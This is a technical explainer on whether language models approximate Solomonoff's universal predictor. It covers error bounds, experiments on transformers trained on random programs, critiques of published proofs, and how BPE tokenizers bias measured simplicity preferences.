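Lempel-Ziv compressors are guaranteed to approach the best possible compression for any source whose statistical behaviour is stable over time and shows up in one long sample. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a simple sequence that falls outside this guarantee, made by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another without gaps. A one-line program generates it, but LZ78 never achieves lasting compression of it, because in the long run every block of digits occurs as often as it would in coin flips. All the numbers below 2^20 make a string of about 20 million bits, which gives a frequency-based compressor almost nothing to use.

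Some short programs also take too much computation for a language model to run. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computing for each input, so it can't carry out many algorithms that are easy to write down. The program for the digits of π is short, but computing the billionth digit takes far more steps than computing the first, and the network does the same number of multiplications for both. The output of random number generators is even harder to predict because it is designed to look patternless. An untrained network's starting weights come from such a generator, so a short program and a seed can reproduce all of them, but gzip and a language model would both treat them as noise.

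More computing helps. In *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, the compressors that did more modelling took longer and produced smaller files. But searching has limits. A computer can try all of the programs of up to 30 bits, of which there are about 2 billion, but not all of those of up to 100 bits, of which there are about 2.5 × 10^30. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a general trade-off between structure and search. If we count the search on a logarithmic scale, the two together can't fall below a certain share of K(x). A searcher who knows more about the form of the program has less to search through, but needs a source for that knowledge.

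Although we can't prove that a program is the shortest, we can still find a short one and test whether it has captured the rule. If a program much shorter than the data also prints the part of the sequence it was not fitted to, it has almost certainly captured the rule, because it is too short to store the continuation. Language models are trained in small steps that each lower the loss, rather than by searching for short programs, so training has nothing to guide it toward a rule that saves no bits until it is complete.

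## Do language models approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor?

No language model can match Solomonoff's universal predictor, because no program can compute it. Researchers disagree about whether language models roughly approximate it. Ordinary transformers can learn to approximate a cut-down version when trained on the output of random programs. For models trained on human text, the published proofs assume the crucial step, and nobody has shown that the probability these models give a sequence falls with program length at the rate the theory requires.

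### Adding up the programs

Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output as it goes. If we choose the bits by flipping a fair coin, any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete, so no counted program is the beginning of another. A string gets a high probability if it has a short program or a great many longer ones. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next after x is M(xa)/M(x).

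Suppose a toy machine has only three working programs. A 2-bit program prints zeros forever, a 4-bit program prints `0101…`, and a 6-bit program prints `00010001…`. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. After a first 0, all three programs are still possible, with weights in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so the next symbol is a 1 with probability 4/21, or 19 percent. After `000`, the alternating program is ruled out, and the probability of a 1 is 1/17, or 6 percent. After `0001`, only the 6-bit program remains, and every later prediction is certain and correct.

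A real reference machine has infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything. No general method can tell which ones will, so we can't compute M. We can only estimate it by running more programs for longer. These estimates rise toward M, but we can't tell how far below it they are.

### The error bound

In the toy example, the sequence `00010001…` has a total surprise of 6 bits, however far it continues. The first 0 adds 1.61 bits, the second 0.30, the third none and the 1 adds 4.09. The total equals the length of the program that produces the sequence. In general, if a program of N bits produces a sequence, M assigns every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least 2^−N, so the total surprise never exceeds N bits. Each symbol that M gave a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of surprise, so this happens at most N times.

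A similar bound holds for sources that involve chance. Let μ be a source whose probabilities a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that does so. As *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) explains, M is also a weighted mixture of all such sources, together with some that a program can only approximate from below. The weight of μ in this mixture is about 2^−K(μ). M(x) is therefore at least 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), which means that M's total surprise exceeds that of the source itself by at most K(μ) bits. Solomonoff's theorem, in the form given by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, turns this into a limit on wrong probabilities:

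Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

The left side adds up the expected squared errors over all symbols a and time steps t. It has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the errors must shrink toward zero. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693. A step where the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 are both off by 0.1 adds 0.02, so an infinite sequence can have at most about 35,000 such steps on average.

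The theorem is only about predictions. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) applies it to how children learn grammar but does not claim that the learner recovers the grammar that produced the sentences.

No computable predictor can have this guarantee. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at every step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor's surprise is then at least one bit for every symbol, however long the sequence runs.

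For a language model, such a sequence is far from simple, because the program that generates it has to contain the model. A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 112 billion bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that can predict every sequence up to some complexity must be roughly that complex itself. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also concludes that very powerful computable predictors must be complex.

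### One bit of probability per bit of program

If a language model behaved like the universal predictor, the log-probability it gives a sequence would fall by about one bit for each extra bit in the sequence's shortest program. By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes the length of that program by at most a constant. This makes the comparison less precise for short strings, but over a wide range of complexities, the slope of negative log-probability against program length should stay near one.

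The rate at which probability falls with complexity matters because complex strings vastly outnumber simple ones. If each extra bit of complexity lowers a string's log-probability by one bit, every level of complexity gets roughly the same total probability, as it did in the networks that compute yes-or-no functions. If the drop is half a bit, complex strings get nearly all the probability, and if it is two bits, the simplest strings do. A model can therefore prefer simple strings and still be far from the universal prior.

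Goldblum and colleagues described the decline in GPT-3's probabilities for number sequences as close to Solomonoff's prior. They didn't give the rate of decline, but we can calculate what rate would support their claim. A simple code for their formulas uses one bit to mark each node of the tree as an operator or a leaf, 1.58 bits to choose among three operators, and one bit to choose between two leaves. Each additional operator comes with another leaf, so it adds 4.58 bits, and the probability should fall by a factor of 24. This is a drop of 3.2 per operator in the natural logarithm, which most software reports.

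The decline should also level off eventually. Thirty patternless digits take about 100 bits to encode, as does a formula with 21 operators, so a longer formula is no improvement on listing the digits.

### Training on the output of random programs

The universal prior can't be computed, but it is easy to sample by running random bits as a program. A model that reaches the lowest possible loss on such samples assigns them their true probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that limiting program length, running time and output length gives a computable version of the prior, which approaches the full one as the limits grow. Their result for neural networks also requires that the network can represent this distribution and that training finds it, assumptions they describe as unrealistic.

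For their experiments they wrote BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, jump, or print. Each random program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time. They trained each network in three sizes on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

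Since nobody can compute the ideal loss, the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on it. They calculated this limit from the length of each generating program after removing its useless instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than the limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose because the true prior also counts every other program with the same output, so these results don't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

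The networks' loss rose with the length of the generating program, as it should if they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The main results report a strong correlation but not how many bits the loss rises for each extra bit of program.

Some of what the networks learned carried over to other data. Training on random programs slightly improved transformers on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, benefited most on sequences where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks directly on such sequences, the largest transformer matched the best possible predictor, which averages over all the rules that could have produced the sequence, as Solomonoff's predictor does with programs.

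The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they were trained on, while LSTMs performed best. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers failed because of how they marked positions, a part of the design that can be replaced. The training had not included the markers for positions beyond 256.

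*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) also uses random computation for pre-training, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies the robustness of learned universal predictors. For models trained on human text, *Learning Universal Predictors* gives only indirect evidence. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, but they didn't test this.

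### What the proofs about language models assume

Young and Witbrock propose that transformers already have some of this ability without training on random programs. They also discuss evidence against their view, including the failure on long sequences, and say that transformers may be poorly suited to imitating arbitrary programs.

Wan and Mei make the stronger claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff's predictor. For any string x, they build a program from the model's weights, the number of tokens to decode, a random seed, and the arithmetic code of x under the model. The program decodes x and then continues it with sampled text, so its output begins with x. They sum 2^−(program length) over all seeds to get Q(x).

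| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| These programs are some of the programs for x, so Q(x) ≤ M(x) | Follows from the construction |
| A lower loss on x shortens its arithmetic code and raises Q(x) | Follows from arithmetic coding |
| The weights add nothing to the program's length | True only because the reference machine contains them |
| Q(x) is close to M(x) | Assumed |
| Q gives the same next-token probabilities as the model | Derived for long contexts, after rescaling |

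Building the weights into the universal machine is legitimate, since the machine is still universal, but it changes what the result means. The prior that the model supposedly approximates then belongs to a machine that already contains the model, and it changes whenever the weights do. If the weights were instead part of the program, Q(x) would be below 2 to the power of minus 112 billion for every string under a model with 7 billion weights.

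The bigger gap in Wan and Mei's argument is that it doesn't show that Q is close to M, since a lower bound can rise and still be far below the quantity it bounds. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim point this out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, and note that a later version of the argument explicitly assumes that Q and M are close.

The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the bound is close, because the rest of the argument works for any predictor. For example, it works for the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which only counts how often each symbol has occurred. Its arithmetic codes also yield programs for x, the sum over seeds is again a lower bound on M(x), and the sum's next-symbol probabilities again match the predictor's. Assuming that this bound is close would lead to the false conclusion that a counting rule for biased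 coins approximates Solomonoff's predictor.

The last row of the table has a smaller flaw. Wan and Mei find that Q's next-token probabilities equal the model's multiplied by t²/(4(t+1)²), where t is the number of tokens so far. For long texts this factor is about 1/4, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The 1/4 comes from adding two bits of coding overhead for every token, but arithmetic coding needs at most two bits for the whole string. Without the extra bits, the factor would approach 1.

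Wan and Mei also tested the theory's prediction that examples in a prompt are more useful when the model is less confident of their right answers. Choosing the examples on which the model was least confident improved its classification of spam messages, emotions and news more than choosing those on which it was confident, especially with smaller models. But this could also be because a model learns little from examples it already gets right.

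### Every predictor prefers something

Every predictor favours the strings it can compress well. Sterkenburg therefore argues that a simplicity preference explains little until someone says which measure of simplicity is meant and why it suits the data.

He extends the point to approximation. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor, up to some limit on program length and running time. The predictor then counts as an approximation to that machine's universal prior. Language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor in this sense, but so does every other computable predictor, however inaccurate.

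The error bound also holds when shorter programs don't get more weight, as long as every computable source gets some. Suppose we generate the program's bits with a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten ones then has a probability of 0.35, while the shorter program `00` has 0.01. This still gives a universal prior with an error bound, though the sources get different weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues independently proved a version of this and used it to choose programs less evenly, which raised their yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

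One could still say that the biased-coin prior favours short programs, because it equals the ordinary, length-weighted prior of some other universal machine. But which programs are short depends on the machine, as Sterkenburg points out, and the theory doesn't specify which machine to use.

The objection weakens the general claim more than it weakens the experiments. Goldblum and colleagues fixed their list of formulas before GPT-3 scored any sequence, so the result could have gone the other way. Sterkenburg calls a related finding, that certain random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, interesting and possibly significant, but he rejects the step from that preference to "the" universal one.

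In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues claim only a "qualitative similarity" between neural networks and Solomonoff's predictor. They say that both allow every hypothesis and favour simpler ones exponentially, but that networks are computable and so can't reproduce a universal distribution.

### Statistics or programs?

Zenil and colleagues argue that training on text can't by itself produce a Solomonoff predictor. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training data, regardless of program length. If outputs of long programs are more probable in the data, a perfectly trained model will also give them higher probability. The researchers accept that a network could still learn to weigh programs by length, but claim that any such tendency would have to come from the architecture or the data, as it does when Grau-Moya and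 colleagues train on the output of random programs.

This is correct about the loss, and it leaves open what real networks do. The researchers offer two kinds of evidence on that question.

One small experiment tested several predictors on 48 binary sequences generated from simple rules. Each predictor saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A two-layer transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54 percent right, hardly better than guessing. Predictors that could search a list of 11,250 candidate rules did better, but favoring short programs reduced their accuracy. Giving equal weight to every rule that fitted the 16 bits got 75 percent right, whereas weighting the programs by 2 to the power of minus their length got 65 percent. The experiment provides very little evidence about language models, because its transformer was tiny and trained on only 16 bits.

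The other evidence comes from 26 versions of open language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights, including Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. The researchers had them predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared the results with 177,591 programs whose lengths they could calculate. A constant sequence took 3.58 bits, a repeated `01` took 6.17 and the most complex rules took 20.43.

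They first checked the error guarantee. If a mixture gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov code a weight of 10 percent, it needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, more bits than that code to encode any sequence. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model needed 4.5 more bits than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on the weight chosen for the code. A mixture that gave the code a weight of one in a thousand could fall about 10 bits behind it and still meet its guarantee. So the researchers followed some models for 256 digits. Three levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would, and three others kept falling further behind.

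A model that gave each of the three digits a probability of one third at every step would be at most about 32 bits behind after 24 digits. At least half of the models did worse than that on some sequence, so they must have confidently predicted some wrong digits. For the three models that levelled off, the worst sequences were random digits. Predicting patterns where there are none would explain this, and would suggest too strong a preference for regular sequences.

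The researchers' second measure comes closest to testing the required slope. They plotted loss against the length of the generating program, fitted a line near the upper edge of the points, and rescaled its slope so that 0 corresponds to the program-weighted mixture and 1 to the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which ignores program length.

| Models | Position between the mixture (0) and the counting code (1) |
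|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 1.42 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion weights | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 1.63 |
| Ministral, 14 billion weights, three stages of training | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Median of all 26 | 0.80 |

By this measure, some models almost exactly match the program-weighted mixture, and the two families move in opposite directions as they grow. But the measure is unstable. Adding a space after each digit moved a Gemma model with 12 billion weights from 2.47 to −1.74. Outside one family, a model's score also correlated with how much probability it gave to tokens other than the three digits, which the test discards. Zenil and colleagues conclude that no effect of size has been established. These problems weaken the evidence for Solomonoff's predictor from scores near 0 as much as the evidence against it from scores above 1.

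They also report that in 80 of 91 tests, no weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs matched the models' predictions. This is weak evidence because a language model has learned far more than these programs, so it will always give some probability to continuations that none of them produces.

### How much computing fits into one prediction?

A transformer does a fixed amount of computing for each token, whereas the universal predictor has to run every program for as long as it takes. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network that simply copied even a cut-down version of the predictor would need enough width to run many programs side by side and as many layers as the longest-running program has steps, which is 1,000 layers in their settings.

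A transformer can get around the limit set by its number of layers in two ways. First, it can find shortcuts. It can reproduce T steps of a machine with a fixed, finite memory using a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T, so a thousand steps might need tens of layers instead of a thousand. These shortcuts don't cover programs in general, which can use unlimited memory. Second, a model can write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives it more computing in total. This helps a reasoning model with a hard problem, but it didn't help GPT-3 in the formula test, where the text contained only the sequence.

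So a transformer that reads a sequence without writing notes could at best approximate a prior that favours programs that are both short and quick to run. One such prior is the speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. It may be a better ideal to compare language models with than Solomonoff's prior, which gives a short program that runs for a billion years as much weight as a fast one of the same length.

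### Letting the data choose the machine

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, concedes that the original comparison between language models and Solomonoff's predictor leaves out training. The predictor works on one sequence at a time, so it can learn from a million documents only if they are joined into one long sequence. It would then also learn from their order, which may be meaningless.

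Young's version assigns weights to all universal machines, each with its own universal prior. Training multiplies each machine's weight by the probability the machine gave to each document, so the machines that predicted the training data best come to dominate. He proves that the resulting predictors are exactly the ordinary universal priors, so training on a dataset amounts to replacing one reference machine with another that suits the data better.

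The error bound also applies to datasets. If the source of the documents starts with a weight of 2^−1000, the total extra surprise is at most 1,000 bits, however many documents there are. Over a million documents, that averages at most 0.001 bits per document.

Young's method is the best available reply to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary, because the training data determine the machine. But his argument that this is the ideal way to learn from a dataset rests partly on the assumption that a known theorem about mixtures of computable sources extends to the sources he needs. He also admits that his method is just as incomputable as Solomonoff's, and that guidance from it may be equally impractical. He keeps the comparison because language models predict remarkably well and, in his view, resemble Solomonoff's predictor in structure.

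The reply also makes the claim harder to test. If training adapts the machine to human text, a sequence is simple when a short program produces it on a machine with English, arithmetic and common formats such as shopping lists built in. A list of formulas that the experimenter fixed in advance measures simplicity relative to a different machine, so GPT-3 could follow Young's ideal closely without its probabilities falling by a factor of 24 per operator.

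Zenil and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment, using sequences that a statistical compressor compresses equally well but whose shortest generating programs differ in length. One candidate is the string of consecutive binary numbers, `011011100…`, which the compressor LZ78 can't shorten in the long run. A predictor that weighs programs would eventually predict it almost perfectly, while one that only tracks frequencies would still have a loss of about one bit per digit. Counting is common in ordinary text, though, so a fair test would need a rule that the model is unlikely to have seen.

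## Is the measured simplicity a product of the tokenizer?

The tokenizer can't explain the main evidence for a simplicity preference, because Goldblum and colleagues compared sequences with the same number of tokens. It could explain most of a preference measured on ordinary text, especially in an untrained model. Tokenizers are fitted to large collections of text, so they encode common phrases in fewer tokens than jumbled letters of the same length. As a result, even a network with random weights gives common phrases far higher probability.

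### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

GPT-2 and many newer models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, or BPE. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) traces the method to a compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994 and other researchers adapted for machine translation in 2016.

BPE starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. A byte is eight bits, and an English letter takes up one byte. BPE finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds a new token for that pair and replaces every occurrence of the pair with it. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

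The table shows five merges on the phrase "she sells sea shells", with an underscore for each space. When several pairs are equally common, the one that comes first in the text is merged first.

| New token | The phrase in tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | `s h e _ s e l l s _ s e a _ s h e l l s` | 20 |
| `_s` | `s h e _s e l l s _s e a _s h e l l s` | 17 |
| `he` | `s he _s e l l s _s e a _s he l l s` | 15 |
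| `_se` | `s he _se l l s _se a _s he l l s` | 13 |
| `ll` | `s he _se ll s _se a _s he ll s` | 11 |
| `lls` | `s he _se lls _se a _s he lls` | 9 |

The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. The word `shells` becomes three tokens (`s`, `he` and `lls`), while `lhsesl`, a jumble of the same letters, stays as six single-letter tokens.

Real tokenizers make thousands of merges or more, learned from gigabytes of text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, Llama 3 about 128,000 and Google's Gemma 3 about 262,000. Most tokenizers also split the text into words, numbers and punctuation before merging, so no token covers two words.

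### What an untrained model gets from its tokenizer

An untrained model assigns nearly the same probability to every token, so each token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a surprise of about log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits, whatever text it stands for. Random starting weights of the usual size add only about 0.2 bits to this average. The total surprise of a text therefore depends almost entirely on its number of tokens.

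GPT-2's tokenizer cuts " in the middle of the night", with its leading space, into six tokens, one per word. The phrase has 27 bytes, and the untrained model gives it a surprise of 94 bits. If the tokenizer cuts 27 random letters into 14 tokens, about two letters each, their surprise is 219 bits. The untrained model therefore gives the phrase about 4 × 10³⁷ times the probability of the random letters. A model that treated all bytes as equally likely would give both strings a surprise of 27 × 8 = 216 bits.

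This preference is for familiar text, which is not always simple. In the example with five merges, the vocabulary has 261 tokens, and an untrained model gives `shells` a surprise of 24 bits. The string `ssssss` is simpler, but it needs six tokens and has a surprise of 48 bits. A row of zeros takes fewer tokens with GPT's real tokenizer, which often merges `0000` into a single token because such rows are common in the text its designers used.

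Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the size of this head start in bits per byte, which is a text's total surprise divided by its length in bytes. They built BPE vocabularies of many sizes from 10 gigabytes of text and computed the surprise of other documents under a uniform model. Larger vocabularies give each text fewer tokens but more surprise per token, so bits per byte usually reach a minimum at some vocabulary size.

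| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest surprise | Bits per byte | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 4.5 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 4.4 |
| Computer code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 9.2 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 3.5 |

The last column follows from the other two. For Chinese, the surprise was 3.21 bits per byte at about a million tokens and was still falling.

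Without a tokenizer, every figure in the third column would be 8. An untrained model with the best English vocabulary could compress English web text to about 40 percent of its original size, which is comparable to gzip's results on Wikipedia text in Delétang and colleagues' tests.

Russian and Hindi have low values partly because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores a Russian letter in two bytes and a Hindi letter in three. This makes their bytes easier to predict than English ones. The best Hindi vocabulary needs only 248 merges, most of which probably rejoin the bytes of single letters.

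A tokenizer that ignores the statistics of text gives an untrained model no advantage. If it cuts text into blocks of k bytes, it needs 256^k tokens, each with a surprise of 8k bits, which is 8 bits per byte for any k. BPE's advantage must therefore come from the text its designers used to build the vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that the model and tokenizer together have learned something, even though the model alone has not.

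The way the tokenizer merges text also matters. Untrained models' surprise on the same English text was 0.88 bits per byte lower with SuperBPE, a BPE variant whose tokens can cover several words, than with ordinary BPE. Both vocabularies had 200,000 tokens. Newer tokenizers also give untrained models a head start. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, a 2026 paper on models without tokenizers, uses an average of 4.73 bytes per token for English web text with a Llama 3.2 model. Assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an untrained model with that tokenizer would have a surprise of about 3.6 bits per byte.

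### Which experiments does this affect?

The GPT-2 experiments avoid the problem because Goldblum and colleagues built every string from two arbitrary tokens, so every string of length ten had ten tokens. A uniform model would give all 1,024 strings the same probability, whatever merges the tokenizer makes. The same argument applies to the untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*, because the paper measured the complexity of token sequences. The small preference in untrained GPT-2 must come from the network.

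For trained GPT-2, arbitrary tokens could still cause a different distortion. In the "she sells" example, the tokenizer always turns `he` into one token, so `h` and `e` would never appear as separate neighbouring tokens in the model's training data. A string alternating those two tokens would be very unlike that data, however simple the pattern is. An experimenter could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of tokens that the tokenizer never merges and averaging over many pairs.

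The GPT-3 formula test gave every digit its own token. The tokenizer would usually make most three-digit numbers single tokens. Not counting commas, thirty zeros would then take 30 tokens and ten three-digit numbers only ten, though both sequences contain 30 digits. A model that gave every token equal probability would assign the zeros a surprise of 469 bits and the three-digit numbers 156 bits, without using any pattern in either sequence. Constant and slowly growing sequences tend to have the shortest formulas, so the usual tokenization would probably have hidden some of the simplicity preference.

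With one token per digit, both sequences have 30 tokens, so a uniform model gives them the same score. But GPT-3 received the number 195 as "1 9 5", and people seldom write numbers that way. Its preference for short formulas might be stronger or weaker with normally written numbers.

The tokenizer is much more likely to distort the results of experiments that score normal text or compare the probabilities of strings with different numbers of tokens. These experiments could appear to show a simplicity preference when the model only favours strings that its tokenizer encodes in few tokens.

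### Tokens or bytes as the unit of length

The simplicity preference concerns sequences of equal length, and the answer can depend on whether length is measured in tokens or bytes. Consider two 60-byte strings, an English sentence and a jumbled block of five letters repeated twelve times. The sentence has 12 tokens, and we can give each the 3.6 bits of surprise that GPT-2 Large gave human text. Suppose each block in the repeated string takes three tokens, the first block has 45 bits of surprise in total, and every later token has half a bit.

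| | English sentence | Repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes | 60 | 60 |
| Length in tokens | 12 | 36 |
| Total surprise | 43 bits | 62 bits |
| Surprise per token | 3.6 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Surprise per byte | 0.7 bits | 1.0 bits |

The repeated block has a lower surprise per token than the sentence but a higher surprise per byte. An experimenter who compared the block with 36 tokens of English text, which would have a surprise of 130 bits, would conclude that the model prefers the simpler string. Comparing it with 60 bytes of English text would give the opposite result.

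Switching to bytes doesn't make a comparison neutral between tokenizers, though researchers often say it does. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can meet three conditions at once:

- Only the true distribution of the data gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever tokenizers they use.
- Untrained models with different tokenizers get the same score.

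Uniform models with different tokenizers give different probabilities to the same texts. A score that meets the first two conditions depends only on those probabilities and has to distinguish different ones, so it can't treat the untrained models as equal.

Bits per byte meets the first two conditions, so it is suitable for testing whether a model and its tokenizer together favour simple text. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer meets the first and third, so it is suitable for measuring how far training has moved the network toward simple text.

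Bits per byte can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested uniform models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, varying only the vocabulary size. The surprise of the correct answer letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte, but accuracy stayed at 22.95 percent, the share of questions whose first option is correct.

### Adding up all the ways to cut a string

Most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way. With the 261-token vocabulary, `shells` has six possible tokenizations, including `s`, `he`, `lls` and `s`, `h`, `e`, `ll`, `s`. A language model gives each one its own probability, but researchers usually count only the one the tokenizer produces, called the canonical tokenization. The true probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations.

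Kris Cao and Laura Rimell argued for using this sum in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021). The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from a sample. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases.

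Summing over tokenizations usually changes the log-probability little. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum for a range of models and datasets in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* In most cases, its log-probability differed from that of the canonical tokenization by at most 0.5 percent, with larger gaps for text with long, complex words. For GPT-2 Large and 200 tokens of human text, 0.5 percent is less than 4 bits. In the cases that *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* estimated, the canonical tokenization accounted for practically the whole sum.

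Summing over tokenizations also doesn't remove the tokenizer's bias toward common text. Under a uniform model with 261 tokens, the canonical tokenization of `shells` has probability 261⁻³. Two other tokenizations have four tokens, two have five and one has six, and together they raise the total by only 0.8 percent. The string `lhsesl` has just one tokenization, so summing slightly widens the gap between the two strings. Summing corrects the calculation of a string's probability, but the tokenizer still splits common text into fewer, longer tokens.

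### Larger vocabularies help small models and hurt large ones

A perfect model could predict text equally well with any vocabulary, as long as the tokenizer loses no information. Real models fall short of this, and Delétang and colleagues tested how the vocabulary affects them. They trained transformers of three sizes on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia with different vocabularies, then compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia that included the training text. The figures are compressed sizes as percentages of the original size, not counting the model weights.

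| Vocabulary | 200,000 weights | 6.4 million weights | 38 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 single characters | 22.9% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| BPE, 1,000 tokens | 25.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| BPE, 2,000 tokens | 25.6% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| BPE, 5,000 tokens | 23.1% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| BPE, 10,000 tokens | 21.3% | 17.0% | 8.9% |
| BPE, 20,000 tokens | 19.3% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

The smallest transformer compressed best with the largest vocabulary. The two larger ones compressed best with single characters instead of BPE tokens, even though their context then covered less text. The largest model's compressed file was about 40 percent bigger with a 20,000-token vocabulary than with single characters.

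A likely explanation is that a small network can't learn all the common letter combinations, so it helps if the tokenizer supplies them. A larger network can learn them itself, and a large vocabulary then mainly makes each prediction harder because there are more tokens to choose from. The comparison between vocabularies is more reliable than the absolute figures. The largest transformer's 6.4 percent is better than the 8.3 percent that Chinchilla reached on the same file with 70 billion weights, and the transformer's training on a tenth of that file could explain only part of the difference.

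### Models that read bytes

Some recent models read single bytes and need no learned vocabulary. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two models, each with about 350 million weights, on the same 10 billion bytes of text, code and mathematics in the same order. One used a BPE vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, and the other processed the bytes in blocks of four and predicted them one at a time.

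The tokenizer's initial advantage almost disappeared during training. The BPE model averaged about 3.4 bytes per token, so its surprise before training would be about 3.8 bits per byte, compared with 8 for the byte model. The BPE model's lead was 0.113 bits per byte after 2 billion bytes of training data and 0.048 after 10 billion (0.916 against 0.963). On text, code and mathematics, its lead was between 4.9 and 9.3 percent.

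This comparison used one pair of models with one seed each, and the byte model had about 5 percent more weights. The code result also depended on the scoring method. With the same passages and context for both models, the BPE model had 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656. When the BPE model scored passages longer than those it was trained on, its result rose to 0.843, which made the byte model look better.

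In a larger comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that byte transformers reached a lower surprise per byte than transformers with a 49,152-token vocabulary when both had the same number of weights. With the same amount of training computation, the token models did better, because a byte model makes about four times as many predictions for the same text. The byte models also had two aids that the token models lacked: a first training phase that predicted four bytes at a time, and extra input vectors for short runs of bytes.

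These byte models also seem to form token-like units on their own. When the researchers had a model with a billion weights copy a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated near the ends of the original words. In another test, they averaged the model's vectors over stretches of about four bytes and ran 7 of its 28 layers on only these averages. The model performed almost as well as before, while the same change badly hurt the token model's performance. This suggests that a byte model learns from its training text much of what BPE builds into a vocabulary in advance.

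Both studies measured how well models predict ordinary text, so they don't show whether byte models prefer simple strings. But they show that a language model can work well without a tokenizer, so researchers could use such models for a cleaner test of that preference.

### What a tokenizer-free test would need

The simplest test would use a byte-level transformer and strings of equal byte length. Each string then has exactly one tokenization, so the chain rule gives its exact probability. A uniform model would give every ten-byte string a surprise of 80 bits, so any consistent departure from 80 bits in an untrained model would come from the network.

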